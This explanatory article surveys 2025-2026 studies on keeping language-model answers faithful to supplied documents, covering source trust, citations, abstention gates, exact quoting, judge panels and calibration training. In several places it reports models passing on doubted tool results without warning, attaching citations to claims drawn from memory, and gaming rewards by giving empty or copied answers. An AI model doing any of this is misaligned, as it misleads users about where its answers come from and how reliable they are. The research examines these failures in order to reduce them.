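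A citation alone can make a claim seem more credible than it is. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), adding a citation to a claim, whether real or fake, raised the error rate on average across seven models. But in some conditions, fake citations reduced errors in Claude, Llama and GPT-5.4 mini, perhaps because they prompted closer scrutiny.

### Telling a model to ignore bad sources

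In Ahdritz and Kleiman's *The SMeL Test* (2025), the prompt told models to judge the quality of sources and disregard untrustworthy ones. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to a fan fiction site. Each document came with a web address showing its supposed origin. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't answer from memory.

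There were three tasks. In the first, a model received one untrustworthy document that answered the question, among irrelevant ones, and should have responded "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document contradicted the untrustworthy one, and the model should have followed the reliable one. The third was to write a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document without using anything from the unreliable one. The table gives the failure rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, where there was one, was Britannica:

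| Model | Only the bad source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

So o3 nearly always chose Britannica over fan fiction when the two disagreed, but nearly always repeated the fan fiction when it had no better source. The models could also say which sources were more trustworthy when asked directly, but they mostly failed to act on this, much like the models that noticed a ladder's length was missing but answered anyway.

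In one summary task, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and should be used with caution, but its summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. In a version with real news articles, the researchers inserted contradictory colours for Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini answered that it didn't know, and when asked to explain, it added that the Reuters article was the more trustworthy of the two.

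As with FACTS Grounding and Vectara's ranking, every prompt included the instruction, so the results can't show whether it helped. The first task also required models to abstain, so it did not measure how often a model would give the answer with a warning about where it came from, which is what many users mean by flagging. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) makes the kind of comparison that the SMeL Test lacks. The researchers gave agents false results from web searches, other models and code execution. The agents often adopted these results, even in place of correct answers they had given without tools. Some questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. Prompting the agents to verify results reduced this overreliance, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Labels showing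 each search result's reliability helped only partly.

An instruction to verify requires the model to take a step such as searching again, whereas "ignore untrustworthy sources" requires only a judgement. That may be why verification prompts worked, although the two experiments are too different for a firm conclusion. When the model has a single attached document and no search, it can check the document only against its memory.

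### Where the statement came from

A citation normally suggests that the model read the source and took the statement from it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this an unverified assumption, because a model can answer from memory and then add a citation that is correct but had no influence on the answer.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the assumption by changing the source and asking again. Suppose the lamp trial were famous enough for a model to have learned its result. The model reads the report, answers that the nurses slept 31 minutes longer, and cites the report. Someone then changes 31 to 44 everywhere in the report and asks the same question. If the model answers 44, it is using the report. If it still answers 31, the figure must come from memory, because the report no longer contains it.

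The researchers did this with dates and other numbers, using 800 factual questions per model, each with five retrieved passages. They could use only answers with a number that also appeared in the passages, and they discarded 19% to 24% of the resulting cases because the second answer contained neither the old value nor the new one. The models were five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The number after each name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model adjusts in training:

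| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

The four larger models still gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. In one example, the researchers changed a date in passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5 7B correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but cited two of the passages as the source.

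In 220 cases, Qwen2.5 7B could give the original value from memory, without any passages. It kept to that value in 13.2% of these cases after the change, but usually followed the altered passage. In the 205 cases where it couldn't give the original value from memory, it kept to that value 2.9% of the time.

In 140 records (25.7%), Qwen2.5 14B gave the altered value, mentioned the one it had learned in training, and added that the source seemed wrong. Asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, and wrote that "this could be an error in the provided information." Nothing in the method called for this, and it is close to what a user who writes "flag doubtful sources" would want. Among the other models, Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5 7B once and the three smallest not at all.

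Objections were rarer when the error was less obvious. When dates were only two to five years off, Qwen2.5 14B objected in 7.9% of records. A mistyped figure in an ordinary report is more like these small changes than like an obvious error, so a reader shouldn't count on a warning.

### What the provenance rates measure

The size of the change also affected the main result. This table gives the share of claims from memory for the two models that the researchers tested at all three distances:

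| Change to a date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is sensible for a model to reject a passage that moves an event by 150 years, and the model may well have read the passage before rejecting it. Abbas and colleagues accept that their method partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest change comes closest to measuring where an answer came from.

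The method is also easy to get wrong. At first the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to answer from memory. Fixing this cut the rate of such apparent answers from memory for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

All six models are small open models from 2024, and the rates for current commercial models could be higher or lower. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, which suggests that larger models might do this more, but Llama had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. The prompts were standard ones for answers with citations and included two worked examples. Strict document-only instructions, which the prompts did not include, might have lowered the rates. The examples also affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5 7B was 5.4% with none and 12.6% with four.

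### Why an automatic support check missed it

Developers often check citations with a program that estimates whether a passage supports a statement. Abbas and colleagues tried four such programs, and none was useful for determining whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. The main one had an average AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

They attribute this to the task itself, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support check passes it. That is a good argument about ordinary use, where the passage contains the remembered value, but it doesn't quite describe their experiment, in which they had removed that value from every passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the value in the claim, so a good check should have rejected all of them. The program did not detect that the dates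 differed. A person who opened the passage, or a plain text search for the number, would have found the mismatch.

If the cited passage contains the statement, the statement is supported, and it often makes little practical difference whether the model took it from the passage or from its training data. If the passage contains something else, the citation is wrong, and a reader who checks the passage will see that. This can happen when a company has changed its refund period and the model gives the old one from its training data.

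The source of a claim still matters when the user wants to know whether the model used the document at all, but an instruction to label statements from memory is hard to follow. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found compares the probabilities a model gives to a value with and without the passages, and ordinary chatbot users can't see those probabilities. The signal ranked claims fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but claims from memory were so rare that more than half of its warnings would have been false alarms on every model. It mostly detected whether the model already knew a fact, and a model can take a fact from the document even when it already knows it.

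## What has to be added to the prompt

An instruction takes only a few words to write, works with any model and takes effect with the next answer. In a 50-question test in Hintsanen's *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o-mini to abstain when it lacked evidence cut its wrong answers from 38% to zero. A single line can also repair a fault left by training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that, after training on mathematics, often put random numbers in the answer field of questions on other subjects. Telling it not to do so raised its accuracy on unfamiliar sets of questions from 43.8% to 49.8%.

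But the model receives an instruction only as more text, and nothing in the software forces the model to follow it. In another of Hintsanen's tests, the same instruction made GPT-4o abstain on all 100 questions and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on only 62. For firmer control, a developer can put a program between the model and the user, or train the model differently.

### A gate that blocks weak answers

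Hintsanen built a gate, a program that withholds an answer if too little supports it. The gate needs no access to the inside of the model. It takes three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- agreement (A), the share of three answers to the same question that match the most common one
- stability (P), the overlap in wording between the answers to the question and to a rephrased version of it
- coverage (C), the share of the answer's main words that also appear in the supplied document

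support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

The gate blocks the answer if the deficit is above 0.55. Suppose a user asks about side effects in the lamp trial, and the model answers "headaches" on the first attempt, "nausea" on the second and "eye strain" on the third. Agreement is then 0.33. With a stability of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.3, the deficit is about 0.72, and the user gets no answer. For the 31 minutes of extra sleep, agreement, stability and coverage might be 1, 0.8 and 0.9, which give a deficit of 0.1.

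The 50 questions were of five kinds, with ten of each. The document contained the answer, lacked it, gave two contradictory answers, or covered the right topic without answering. The last ten questions were unanswerable but demanded a confident reply. A perfect system would answer ten questions and abstain on 40, or 80%. Each cell gives accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions, in per cent, with correct abstentions counting towards accuracy:

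| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62 / 38 / 42 | 70 / 30 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 30 |
| Instruction only | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 94 / 6 / 76 |
| Gate only | 80 / 20 / 60 | 82 / 18 / 62 | 76 / 24 / 56 |
| Both | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 96 / 4 / 78 |

Hintsanen calls the wrong answers hallucinations, but some repeated one of two contradictory sources rather than inventing something. The gate was weakest on these contradictions. With the gate alone, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered seven of the ten questions with contradictory sources. Their answers followed one source consistently, so they agreed with each other and used words from the document. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit. The instruction caught all of these cases in both models, but it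 also made each model decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate let all ten answers through.

Hintsanen concludes that both the instruction and the gate were needed to get close to zero wrong answers. The table doesn't support this for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which did exactly as well with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate removed one more wrong answer out of 50.

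The 100-question test makes a better case for the gate. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the models received no document. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, so the number of hallucinations is 100 minus the number of abstentions, and accuracy is the same as abstention:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini abstained | GPT-4o abstained | GPT-3.5-turbo abstained |
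|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction only | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Gate only | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Both | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The gate stopped the 38 answers that GPT-3.5-turbo gave despite the instruction. But the test favours the gate, because coverage is always zero without a document, so even three identical answers need a stability of at least 0.35 to pass. True answers also counted as errors, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100. The test therefore shows that a gate can block answers, but not that it blocks the right ones.

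The samples are also small. Even with zero errors on 40 unanswerable questions, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. Hintsanen wrote the 50 questions by hand, used one wording of the instruction and tested only older OpenAI models. By Hintsanen's count, the combined method needs about 22 model calls per question, although the steps listed in the paper seem to add up to only seven.

### Quoting before answering

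The gate's coverage score only counts shared words. A stricter approach is to have the model extract exact passages from the document, answer from those passages alone, and then attach a quote to each claim. Anthropic's sample prompt includes an instruction to remove any claim for which the model can't find a supporting quote and leave empty square brackets in its place. The prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, includes the rule "Never paraphrase, modify, or add to the original text" and requires an empty list if a document has nothing relevant.

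For the lamp report, the model would first copy out passages such as "48 night-shift nurses at one hospital" and "slept 31 minutes longer on average". For side effects and funding, it should write "No relevant quotes found". Suppose that its draft then contains these four claims:

| Claim | Quote the model attaches | Is the quote in the report? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bright-lamp group slept 31 minutes longer on average. | "slept 31 minutes longer on average" | Yes | Keep |
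| Two nurses had headaches. | "two nurses reported headaches" | No | Delete |
| Bright lamps help shift workers sleep. | "slept 31 minutes longer on average" | Yes | Narrow |
| The report does not mention funding. | None | No quote to check | Keep |

Software, or a user with the "find" command, can decide the first two cases by searching the report for the exact words. This is better than asking the model to check itself, because a model that invents a headache can also invent the sentence reporting it.

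The search can't detect that the third claim is too broad for its quote. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for summarising several documents, makes the same point about that system's matching step and scores support separately. Such scoring is less reliable than a text search, since the automatic support checks missed altered dates in cited passages. An exact match also can't show that the summary left out how the nurses got their lamps, or that the report's 31 should have been 13.

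The last claim, about funding, is a problem for the deletion rule. No quote can show that something is missing, so a model that follows the rule strictly will delete the claim, even though the user needs it. The prompt should exempt statements about what the document lacks. Searching the document for "fund", "sponsor" and "grant" is a rough way to check the funding claim.

Models copy fairly well even from text that contradicts their memory, but they often change a word or a comma. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on writing education plans. It found that 95% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotes from parents appeared word for word in the transcript, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4 and 41% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ignoring punctuation raised both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to 59%. The test had only ten cases,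 and the prompt asked for the parents' own words without demanding exact quotes. Still, a strict filter would have deleted many claims because of punctuation alone. *Attributable by Construction* avoids this by trying an exact match first, then accepting a close one, and dropping the claim only if both fail.

A developer can also ensure that almost all quotes are exact. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) did this in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, with aircraft maintenance in mind, where a paraphrased procedure may not comply with the approved manual. Once the model writes an opening square bracket, their program allows it only to continue a passage from the document or close the bracket. In tests on three small models, 98% to 100% of quotes were exact with the program, compared with 37% to 96% without it, depending on the model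 and the questions.

This roughly doubled the average time per answer and made the text slightly less fluent on most measures. It also requires access to the model's probability for each possible next word, which a chat window doesn't provide. An exact quote can still be the wrong one. On medical multiple-choice questions, the quoted text matched the correct answer only 38% to 51% of the time.

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used an exact-match filter to check a model's quotes from a company's encyclopedia of about 410,000 plant and animal species. The prompt described the rules, but software enforced them. Of 10.8 million possible entries, the model declined to fill in 37%, and the filter rejected another 9% because the quote wasn't in the text. Without the filter, about 15% of the entries the model filled in would have had a faulty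 quote. Yet a check of the stored records found only 90% of the quotes word for word in the source, although the filter should have excluded the rest. The text or the matching rule may have changed in the meantime. The encyclopedia itself was written by a language model, so even an exact quote might only repeat another model's mistake.

Most errors occur when the model turns quotes into its own sentences. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) analysed human-labelled answers in *Copying Is Not Grounding* and found that the source passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. After an exact-match check, a reader's time is therefore best spent comparing each claim with its quote.

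### Repeating the question and judging the answers

Some questions have an answer that software can't look up in this way. For these, one can ask several times and have a second model, called a judge, pick out the right answers. The two-answer consistency check is a simple relative of this method. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, calculate how far it could go. If a model has a probability p of answering a particular question correctly, and the attempts are independent, then

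chance that all N attempts are wrong = (1 − p)^N

In one of the researchers' tasks, a small Qwen model correctly found the sixth word of a sentence 46% of the time. The prompt already allowed the model to answer "I don't know", but the researchers counted that as a failure too. At that rate, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.54⁵, or about 5%, and the chance that ten all fail is 0.2%.

A correct answer among many attempts doesn't help until someone identifies it. A judge that accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones would accept about 34.5 right answers and 13.5 wrong ones from 100 attempts at the sixth-word task, so 28% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The researchers pass the accepted answers to a panel of further judges, who decide by majority vote. By their formula, a panel of five equally good judges reduces the share of wrong answers to about 4%, and a panel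 of 17 to about 0.5%.

These numbers assume that attempts are independent. That is reasonable for answers from separate conversations, but p differs from question to question. Suppose that a model gets half of all questions right. If it has a 50% chance on each question, ten attempts will all fail on about one question in 1,000. If it always gets the same half right and the other half wrong, ten attempts will all fail on half of the questions, and repetition achieves nothing. The formula still holds, but p is zero for the questions the model gets wrong. Rautenberg and Schippkus knew p because they had run each task 10,000 times with a known answer, which nobody does for a real question.

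Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model repeats the same mistake. Two versions of Qwen3 answered each problem eight times, with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller version were the same 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning, so it didn't make voting among the repeated answers less useful overall. But when a reasoning model makes a mistake, asking it the same question again is less likely to expose it.

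Independence is even more doubtful for judges. To test their formula, Rautenberg and Schippkus used an artificial judge, a program that took the correct verdict and reversed it at random a quarter of the time. Its errors were independent by design, so the close match with the formula confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested real ones. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives the number of independent votes that the panel was really worth:

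effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best single member. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and people often disagreed about these pairs, so some of the shared errors are debatable. The gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges was smaller on two other sets of questions, at 14 and 8 percentage points.

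Using a better checker seems to help more than adding checkers. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small models answer reasoning problems four times and called a checker only when the answers differed. A stronger model as the checker beat a majority vote by 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points on three sets of problems. When each small model checked its own answers under the same rules, the results were 2.2 to 3.3 points worse than a majority vote. The method therefore offers little to someone who already uses the strongest model available. The checker also never saw problems on which a model gave the same wrong answer all four times.

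### Training a model to report its confidence

The measures so far leave the model unchanged. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), developed at MIT by Damani and colleagues, changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions and receives a reward for each answer, and the training adjusts it to earn more. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. RLCR also has the model state a confidence q and subtracts the Brier score:

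reward = y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. As with the Brier score alone, exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward. Giving a deliberately bad answer with low confidence also lowers it, because when the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², where p is the chance of being right.

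The formula needs both parts. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions with supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. To separate the effect of training from that of the prompt, they tested each version with and without an instruction to analyse its own uncertainty. The table gives the calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect:

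| Training | Asked to analyse its uncertainty | Familiar kind of question | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the instruction improved the ordinary model by 0.03, while RLCR without the instruction improved it by 0.28. A user can ask for a confidence figure in a prompt, but that gives the model no information about how often its earlier answers marked "90%" were right. Training compares the figure with the result thousands of times and adjusts the model accordingly. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the ordinary reward.

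MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (April 2026) reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%. That figure matches the result on familiar questions. On the six other sets, the error fell by about half, to 0.21, which is still large. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error on familiar questions only from 0.36 to 0.23. It also improved ranking less than calibration. The AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69, so a user who discarded the low-confidence answers would still lose many right ones.

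The choice of reward can also create new faults. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported, the model learned to copy, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. They avoided this by rewarding only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added something beyond the question. Across their tests, this reward typically cut the unsupported share of the sentences the model wrote itself by 38%.

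### What each measure costs and leaves over

| Measure | Cost | Access needed | Errors left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A few lines of text | Any chat window | Gaps the model misses, or notices but ignores |
| Gate | Several to about 22 calls per question | A program around the model | Consistent answers that ignore a contradiction |
| Quotes with exact match | A longer answer and a text search | Any chat window, or a simple program | Real quotes that don't support the claim, and left-out qualifications |
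| Forced copying | About twice the time | The model's word probabilities | Exact but irrelevant quotes |
| Repetition with judges | One call per attempt and per verdict | Separate conversations, or a program | Mistakes that the model repeats or the judges share |
| RLCR | Thousands of questions with known answers, and the computing power to train | The model's parameters | Wrong answers with a better warning, and weaker calibration on new subjects |

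For someone using a chatbot to read a single report, asking for quotes offers the most protection for the effort, because the "find" command takes seconds to show whether a quote is invented. A developer who processes thousands of reports can automate that search and use a stronger model to judge whether each quote supports its claim. If a claim could affect a patient's treatment, a person should still read the passage around the quote, because neither the search nor a model that sees only the quote would reveal that the nurses chose their own lamps.
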